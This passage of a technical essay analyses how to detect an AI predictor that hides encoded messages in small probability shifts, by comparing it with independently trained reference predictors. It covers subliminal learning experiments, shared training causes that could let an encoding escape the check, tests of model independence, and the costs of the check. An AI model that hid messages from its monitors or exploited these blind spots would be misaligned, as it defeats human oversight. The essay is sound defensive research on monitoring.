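The tester can find a pattern like this without any references by asking the checked predictor the same question twice, once with Oslo in the context and once with Lima, and comparing the answers. If the predictor is deterministic, the question's difficulty and the model's other errors are the same both times, so even a small shift in the answer is noticeable. This works only for facts that the tester thinks to vary, and a shift may just be a harmless effect of the wording.

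## Whether independently trained predictors could carry the same encoding

A *shared encoding* escapes the check only if the checked predictor and its references make the same shifts on the same questions, which would require the same rule and the same message. Chance alone is very unlikely to cause this, but something that affects every training run could. The evidence about chance is mostly theoretical. The evidence about common causes comes mainly from experiments in which one language model learned from another's output, and none involved forecasts.

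### Why chance is unlikely to produce a match

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will almost never produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the Guardrail has filtered them, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A serious harm would usually take many wrong answers that all contribute to it. Among networks with the same training loss, very few should produce such a pattern of errors, and training should not favour those few because it never rewards a network for the effects of its answers.

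To turn this into a bound, they sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, which are groups with nearly the same loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band. At every point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start, and training raises the fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short, because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over bands. It is harder to show that C_bad and R_shell are small. The paper gives reasons to think they are, but no measurements.

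One reason is geometric. Suppose a network can err in a million independent directions, and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. If all combinations of errors of a given size are equally likely, those 10,000 directions will contain 1% of the total squared error on average, and by the paper's formula, the chance that they contain 2% or more is below 10^−849.

The mental-health chatbot gives an even smaller number. Bengio and colleagues suppose that the harm requires the Guardrail to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users, or 10,000 turns in all. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

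(10^−2)^10,000 = 10^−20000.

They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A network that misjudges one slow manipulation will probably misjudge similar ones. If all 10,000 errors came from ten independent weaknesses, each present in one Predictor in a hundred, the fraction would be 10^−20. That is still tiny, but it is 19,980 orders of magnitude larger than if the errors were independent.

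The theorem also isn't about hidden messages, because a predictor can send one without causing the specified harm and so may not count as dangerous. But similar reasoning applies to the check. In the running example, the tester needs about 4,950 questions to detect an encoding without knowing the code. If a reference's errors were pure noise, they would match the direction of the encoded shift on about half of those questions. The chance of matching on all 4,950 is 2^−4,950, or about 10^−1490.

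The check can work even if encodings are common, as long as they differ between predictors. Suppose half of all training runs developed an encoding, each using one of a million equally likely rules. The chance that any of four reference predictors used the same rule as the checked predictor would be about two in a million.

If many predictors carried unrelated encodings, the references' encodings would widen the baseline that the tester measures from them, and the checked predictor's encoding would fall within the normal range on the variance test. A test for a particular code would still work, because the references' unrelated shifts wouldn't follow that code.

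Games provide some evidence that separate training runs settle on different conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) notes that agents trained together typically develop arbitrary conventions, or "handshakes", that fail with agents from other runs of the same algorithm. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) paired agents from different runs and found that changing the training method made them much more compatible. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), one type of agent played as well with copies trained from other random seeds as with itself. Whether conventions match therefore depends on the training method and on how the agent represents the game.

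### Training finds improbable networks

Training can find something even if it is extremely unlikely to appear at random initialisation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random weights would behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Yet ordinary training produced this model, and nothing is wrong with it.

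Much of that increase presumably comes from reducing the loss, which is why Bengio and colleagues compare only Predictors with the same loss. The example still shows that a small R_shell isn't enough. Even if R_shell were 10^−20000, training could cancel that advantage by favouring dangerous Predictors by a factor of 10^20000, so the argument depends on C_bad being much smaller than 10^20000.

Other results give the rarity argument some support. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image-recognition network with the added objective of doing badly on a separate set of pictures. This "poisoned" network still did well on its training data. The region of similar networks around it was larger than a normal network's for much of training but smaller by the end, so random weights would be less likely to fall in its final region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also found a smaller final region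 for poisoned networks on two image datasets, where adding wrong labels equal to about 3% of the training data noticeably shrank the region.

Those networks had learned to make obvious mistakes. An encoding that moves a forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 adds only about 0.00035 bits to the expected loss, so the region around a predictor that carries it may be hardly any smaller than the region around one that doesn't. Small encoded shifts lie in directions that barely affect the loss, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument is weaker when harmful errors lie in such directions, because dangerous predictors are then less rare.

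### Looking for counterexamples

Bengio and colleagues propose to test their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by searching for them across many independent training runs. Finding many in one loss band would show that a proposed small value of R_shell was wrong.

Finding no dangerous Predictor would prove much less than finding one. If 300 runs produced none, and the search was certain to recognise one, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs, so no experiment could confirm a rate like 10^−20000. A search can also miss a dangerous Predictor, particularly if the encoding uses a secret key. Bengio and colleagues accept that sampling alone can't certify rarity, and say that certification needs structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling.

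The tester could use the same runs to check whether encodings recur, by looking for pairs of predictors that deviate from the rest in the same way. Twenty trained predictors make 190 pairs. This check would find an encoding shared by a few runs. If all twenty had it, comparing them would not reveal it, and the tester would have to look for it in each predictor separately.

### Causes that act on every run

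Multiplying small probabilities is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the training data gives every run the same encoding, and that otherwise each run has a one-in-a-million chance of developing it. Two runs will then share the encoding about 1% of the time, but multiplying the two one-in-a-million chances gives one in a trillion. The programs in the missile experiment failed together for a similar reason, although no team had copied another.

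The most obvious common cause is the training data. Someone could plant documents that tie an irrelevant fact, such as the name of a city, to slightly higher or lower probabilities. The objective, the prior or the training software could have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an engineered prior or dataset. This gap is serious for the check because the prior and the data define the honest posterior. If they contain the pattern, a perfectly trained predictor will reproduce it, so better training will make the reference predictors share it more exactly.

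An older model can also give all the predictors the same encoding if it helped prepare their training data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write and filter training data for other models and label which answers are better. Predictors may also coordinate on an encoding without communicating, if each can work out which convention the others are likely to choose.

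### Traits passed on through unrelated numbers

Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
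3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls, although its training data contained only numbers. The rate depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. The students named cats 3% of the time when training could change all their weights freely, and 87% of the time when it was restricted to a very simple kind of change. More data also strengthened the effect, and unrestricted training needed orders of magnitude more of it. Training a predictor from scratch is unrestricted but uses a vast amount of data, so these results don't show how strongly the effect would apply to it.

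In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a conditional rule, which is closer to a code than a simple preference for owls is. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, and in English otherwise. They trained the students only on number lists and the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. The students then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names or no names. The rule also worked for names the teacher had never seen in training.

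A student trained on only the numbers, without the probabilities, needed 50 times as much data, and its rate peaked at 17%. Even so, a hidden rule that tied the model's behaviour to a fact in the prompt passed from one model to another through text that showed neither the fact nor the behaviour. Reference predictors trained on the checked predictor's answers could acquire its encoding in the same way.

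### When the models have different origins

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls didn't pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for a skill, letter counting. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student that started from the same Qwen model improved from 27% to 60% accuracy at letter counting. Nvidia's Nemotron model stayed at about 9%, although it reached 81% when they trained it on letter counting directly.

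One explanation is that the teacher's trait changes its output in a way that depends on its internal wiring. A student with the same wiring can reproduce the change most easily by adopting the trait, while an unrelated student can't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which pushing a model's internal activity along the direction for a trait helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait, but less reliably when the direction came from a different model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the teacher and student must start from the same weights.

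More recent experiments contradict that stronger claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small models that differed in one or more respects. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Difference between teacher and student | Clear successes | Median increase among them |
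|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so no shared feature was strictly necessary for transfer. But the typical effect was much smaller between models with different starting weights. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

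The advantage of close relatives disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the different teacher influenced the student more than a teacher derived from the student's own model did. This is partly because the full set includes probabilities for the animal's name. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

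This matters for predictors because their main output is probabilities. If a developer trains a reference predictor on the checked predictor's forecasts, the reference is trained to reproduce the checked predictor's shifts, and it can learn them even if the two models are unrelated.

### Choosing references that haven't inherited the encoding

These experiments suggest that reference predictors should start from separately drawn random weights and never train on the checked predictor's answers. Released answers can end up on public websites or in a later model's training data, so the safest approach is to train the references only on data that predates the checked predictor's first released answer. A developer should also exclude text from any older model that helped train the checked predictor.

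Removing obvious mentions of the suspected message isn't enough, as the number lists show. Asking a reference directly about a suspected trait isn't enough either. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in other tasks, such as writing a short story.

Even the starting weights need checking. Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights didn't, and they had to train new ones. (These were a separate set from the models in the seed studies described earlier.)

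*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, which requires both models' weights. Units inside a network are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in a model with a separate start. If one model derives from the other, matching units tend to keep their numbers. Among 210 pairs of models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had been trained much further.

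Someone could defeat that test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues also built one that first works out which units correspond. Both tests detect only a shared starting point. A model that learned entirely from another model's outputs still passes as independent, so the tests can't rule out subliminal learning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how developers can test whether another model was trained independently of theirs. This test requires their own training data and either a lot of text from the other model or retraining several models.

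Traits are hard to pass between unrelated models, which also helps the tester. If only close relatives of the checked predictor can decode an encoding, an unrelated reference is unlikely to share it, and the encoded shifts will remain in the residual. A person may see nothing suspicious in these shifts, but Dubiński and colleagues could identify the number lists most typical of their French-speaking teacher by comparing each list's probability under the teacher and under the original model.

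Some encodings can pass between model families because they depend on meaning. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a political or religious preference answered ordinary questions, and student models from other families picked up the preference from the answers even after filters removed every explicit mention of it. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the answers, which people and language models could often identify. An explanation could spread an encoding to unrelated reference predictors in the same way, though a careful reader might notice it.

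### An encoding in only some of the references

Suppose two of the four references carry the same encoding and message as the checked predictor. Their average then contains half the shift, so only 0.025 of the original 0.05 in log-odds remains in the residual. The encoding adds 0.025² = 0.000625 to the variance, an increase of 1.25% instead of 5%. By the same formula as before, the tester needs

2 × (2.487 / 0.0125)² ≈ 79,000 questions,

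or 16 times as many. If the tester knows the code, the number only quadruples.

| References with the encoding | Signal left in the residual | Questions, code unknown | Questions, code known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 4,950 | 124 |
| One of four | 0.0375 | 15,600 | 220 |
| Two of four | 0.025 | 79,000 | 495 |
| Three of four | 0.0125 | 1.3 million | 1,980 |
| All four | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

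A tester can do much better by not treating the references as a single group. When two of them share the encoding, they and the checked predictor all shift together, while the other two don't. The average of the three minus the average of the two contains the full shift of 0.05, and without an encoding its variance would be only

0.2² × (1/3 + 1/2) ≈ 0.033.

The tester doesn't know which models belong together, but there are only 15 ways to divide five models into two groups. Testing all 15 with a Bonferroni correction takes about 4,500 questions, slightly fewer than the original test needs when none of the references has the encoding.

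This method can produce its own false alarms, since honest models also form groups when they share data or a developer. It also doesn't show which group carries the encoding. If three of the four references carry it, the clean one will look like the outlier. If all four carry it, grouping won't reveal it, and consensus sampling will also fail because it needs enough safe models.

### What separate data and developers can exclude

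Different choices of reference remove different common causes.

| Possible common cause | New random seed | Separate training data | Another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Removed | Remains | Removed, unless both began with the same published model |
| Planted documents | Remains | Removed, unless copies are in both datasets | Removed only if the data differ |
| Answers from the checked predictor or an older model | Remains | Removed if neither dataset contains them | Remains if both use the same generated text |
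| Objective or prior | Remains | Remains | Removed only if the developer designs its own |

Separate training data protect best against someone who can tamper with only one dataset. They protect less well against someone who publishes the same pattern on thousands of websites, because some copies will probably reach both datasets. Removing exact duplicates would miss reworded copies, so the developers would have to divide the data by source or by subject, and dividing by subject would make honest predictors disagree much more.

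Using a predictor from another developer adds protection against a dishonest employee or a fault in one company's software. It helps less if both companies buy data from the same supplier or use the same model to generate training text. Two companies that followed the published Scientist AI design could also both inherit a flaw in the design's objective, even if their staff, data and computers were different.

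None of these measures can rule out a cause nobody has thought of. Changing Oslo to Lima in the context of the predictor being checked could still reveal an encoding of the city, no matter how many other predictors shared it.

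## What the check costs

Almost all the cost of the check comes from training the reference predictors. If one training run costs T and one answer costs q, a check with K references and n questions costs

K × T + n × (K + 1) × q.

The checked predictor already exists, so only the K references need training, but all K + 1 models have to answer the questions. For a frontier model, the training cost T is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while the cost q of answering a question can be well under a dollar.

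### The price of one more training run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 15–35% utilisation and a price of $1.50–$3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, the Grok 4 run would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

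That is probably too high, because Denain and Wu chose a low utilisation to suit the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the similar H100. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its 2024 computing budget on the final runs for its released models. The budget below uses $500 million per run, though the largest runs may cost more.

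Repeating a training run costs less than developing the original model. OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research computing budget on final training runs, and the rest on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A reference predictor also saves on staff, because it uses a recipe that already works and so needs little new research. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* attributes 29–49% of development cost to research staff.

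Repeated training runs are still expensive enough to explain why the known public sets of them contain only small models. The largest PolyPythias models, for example, have 410 million parameters.

### One, two or four references

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The table uses 30 cents as the price of an answer because the checked predictor will probably be a new and expensive model.

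The table also uses the running example, in which each model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds and the encoding shifts each answer by 0.05. The third column is for a tester who has to estimate the baseline from the references' answers to the same questions.

| References | Questions, baseline known | Questions, baseline estimated | Training | Answers, baseline known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
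| 1 | 12,700 | Impossible | $0.5 billion | $7,600 |
| 2 | 7,100 | 14,300 | $1 billion | $6,400 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 6,600 | $2 billion | $7,400 |

Even with unlimited references, the tester would need about 3,170 questions. If the baseline is known, adding a second reference costs $500 million in training and saves about $1,200 on answers. Answers cost more with four references than with two, because five models have to answer each question.

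Training more references to save on questions therefore makes sense only when suitable questions are scarce. There may not be 12,700 good forecasting questions on a narrow subject, especially if their errors have to be independent. The better reason to train more references is that a single one can't provide a baseline. If it differs from the predictor, the tester can't tell from that gap alone whether the gap is unusually large or which model caused it. Two references give one baseline gap per question, and four give a much better estimate of the spread.

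Four references would cost $2 billion. That is about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Josh You puts at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The burden varies between developers. Denain and Wu estimate that repeating all the final runs four times would have added about 38% to OpenAI's research computing bill, but about 90% to that of MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer.

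Falling prices for running AI models hardly change this budget, because answers are already a tiny part of the total. Roodman and Bye estimate that the running cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, but their estimate doesn't cover training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the fall in running costs, from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

Better training methods don't make the check much cheaper, because a reference trained with a new method no longer has the same recipe as the checked predictor. Cheaper computing helps, but Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing falls only about a sixth as fast as the price of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

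### Reusing parts of the original run

A developer can avoid full retraining by fine-tuning several copies of one base model with different seeds. This takes little enough compute to repeat many times, at least with small models. Comparing the copies can reveal an encoding that arose during one copy's fine-tuning, but not one that was already in the base model, because every copy will inherit it. The shared starting weights also make it easier for traits to pass between copies if one trains on another's answers.

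Saved checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers store during training, cost almost nothing extra and can help show when a deviation began. If the predictor starts giving higher answers for Oslo and lower ones for Lima between two checkpoints, the tester can look at what it learned in between. But the checkpoints all come from the same run, so those saved after an encoding formed will usually contain it. Very early ones may be free of it but will also have learned much less.

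As a middle option between these and full retraining, a developer could return to a checkpoint and repeat only the last part of the run with a new data order. If the last tenth of training costs a tenth of the whole, each reference costs $50 million, and four cost $200 million. Comparing the predictor with these references can expose an encoding that formed by chance in that last tenth, but not one already present at the checkpoint.

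Smaller models are another option. By Denain and Wu's formula, a model that needs 1% of the computing costs about 1% as much, or $5 million in this example. Developers may already have some. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says experiments with training methods are essential before a company commits to an expensive run. Models from these experiments could serve as references if the developer kept them.

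Small models are probably more useful for testing the check than for running it. A developer could train twenty of them, plant an encoding in one and see how many questions it takes to find the encoding. This would show whether the statistical tests work on real errors, though it wouldn't give the baseline for a frontier model.

### Borrowing a weaker model

Using another developer's model avoids the training cost. Some companies publish a model's weights, so the tester can run it and read its probabilities directly. The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka compared these open-weight models with the best closed ones on a fixed benchmark index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and a closed model had first reached 337 about three months earlier.

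Three months is a substantial difference at the current pace. Epoch AI also found an average lag of three months on its own index, and compared the gap in ability to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag depends on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* estimated it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. New forecasting questions are probably more like the private tests, because no model can have seen the answers in training.

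A weaker reference causes gaps unrelated to hidden encodings in two ways. It may lack facts, which shifts its answers on particular subjects, and it may use the facts it has less well, which makes its errors larger. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.2, a tester with one such reference and a known baseline needs about 79,000 questions instead of 12,700. Four such references are only as useful as one full-strength reference, provided their errors are independent.

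Weaker references can also make the check miss an encoding. If the tester assumes that the checked predictor's errors are as large as theirs, four such references predict a residual variance of

0.4² × (1 + 1/4) = 0.20.

The true variance for the stronger predictor is only 0.2² + 0.4²/4 = 0.08. The checked predictor could then shift every answer by almost 0.35 in log-odds, enough to turn 0.70 into 0.77, without exceeding the expected variance. The tester needs another way to estimate the stronger model's honest errors, which probably requires at least two models of similar strength.

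Open weights don't come with full information about the training data. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A tester therefore can't easily check what such a model knows or whether it learned from the checked predictor. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, so a MiniMax model would be a questionable reference if the checked predictor were a version of Claude.

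Running a borrowed model is cheap compared with training one. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one configuration Mozilla lists for it needs at least 64 chips. At the hourly prices Denain and Wu assume, 64 chips cost roughly $100 to $200 an hour, though newer chips may cost more.

### Different tokens and missing probabilities

Language models divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "disinflation" as a single token, while another splits it into "dis", "infl" and "ation". Their next-token probabilities are then for different pieces of text, so the tester can't subtract one from the other. Multiplying the token probabilities gives each model's probability for the whole word or text, which is usually close enough for a comparison. Methods that combine models at every token need a shared vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies.

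With an ordinary language model, the tester might use the probability of "yes" as the forecast. But the model may split that probability among "yes", "Yes" and a version with a space in front, so the tester should add these up, and do the same for "no". A predictor that reports a number for each statement largely avoids this problem.

Some companies don't provide the probabilities. The tester can ask the model to write down a percentage, but its answers may cluster around round numbers. The tester can also sample "yes" or "no" many times and count. For a probability near 0.70, 100 samples give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, or about 0.22 in log-odds. If all four references require this, the tester needs about 7,600 questions instead of 4,950, and about 3 million samples. At 30 cents per sample, the total is around $900,000, which is far more than reading the probabilities directly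 would cost but far less than a training run.

### Checking a predictor in daily use

Training the references is most of the cost of a single check, but running them may cost more if every answer from a popular system is checked. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If four references with similar running costs had also answered every request, they would have added about $9.5 billion in those six months, nearly five times the cost of training them in this example.

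Auditing a random 1% of requests would reduce that to about $95 million. The number of answers the tester needs doesn't grow with traffic, so for a service that answers a million questions a day, 4,950 questions are 0.5% of one day's total. The operator should choose the questions only after the predictor has answered them.

A random sample works poorly if the encoding is rare. If it affects only one answer in ten, the average increase in variance falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the tester needs about 495,000 questions. If the affected answers are all on one subject, sampling that subject separately brings the number back down to 4,950. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum sample for each important subject.

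Operators should check high-stakes answers first, preferably before release. For a system with a Guardrail, these include estimates close to the threshold at which the Guardrail would block an action. This is a good way to catch large deviations that could change a decision. It is less useful for catching hidden messages, which a predictor can place just as easily in low-stakes answers, such as those about football, so some of the checks should still be on random questions.

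Selecting questions by their answers can also bias the test. If the tester audits only forecasts above 0.90, they will tend to pick cases where the checked predictor's ordinary error was upward, so even an honest predictor will seem biased. Selecting by subject avoids this. If the tester has to select by answer, they can apply the same rule to each reference predictor in turn and use the results as the baseline.

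Stopping early saves questions as well. A *sequential probability ratio test* keeps a running total of the evidence. In the running example with four references and a known baseline, the total starts at zero, and each residual r adds

0.476r² − 0.0244.

For each residual, the tester adds to a running total the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that residual is with the encoding than without it. A residual of 0.1 lowers the total by about 0.02, and one of 0.5 raises it by about 0.09. The tester flags the predictor if the total reaches 2.77 and stops without flagging if it falls to −1.56. These limits keep the false alarm rate to about 5% and give about an 80% chance of detecting the encoding.

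On average, the test stops after about 2,300 questions for an honest predictor and 3,150 for one with the encoding, compared with 4,950 for the fixed test. Some runs will take longer than 4,950. Stopping early saves only a few thousand dollars per check, but it matters more when the operator repeats the check every week or has few suitable questions.

Consensus sampling uses computation differently because it has to process every answer it protects. In each round of the method by Kalai and colleagues, one model generates a sample and every model computes that sample's probability. With three models and a limit of four rounds, an answer takes at most four samples and 12 probability evaluations. In the earlier three-model example, where a round released an answer 62% of the time, the average is about 1.6 samples and 4.7 evaluations.

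The check takes more computation when the models rarely agree. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the operator allows 44 attempts, a request takes about ten samples and 30 evaluations on average, and at most 44 samples and 132 evaluations. Evaluating a finished text is usually faster than writing one, because a model can process all of the text's tokens at once. An operator who can't run the check on every answer could reserve it for one-word decisions about whether to release a high-stakes answer.
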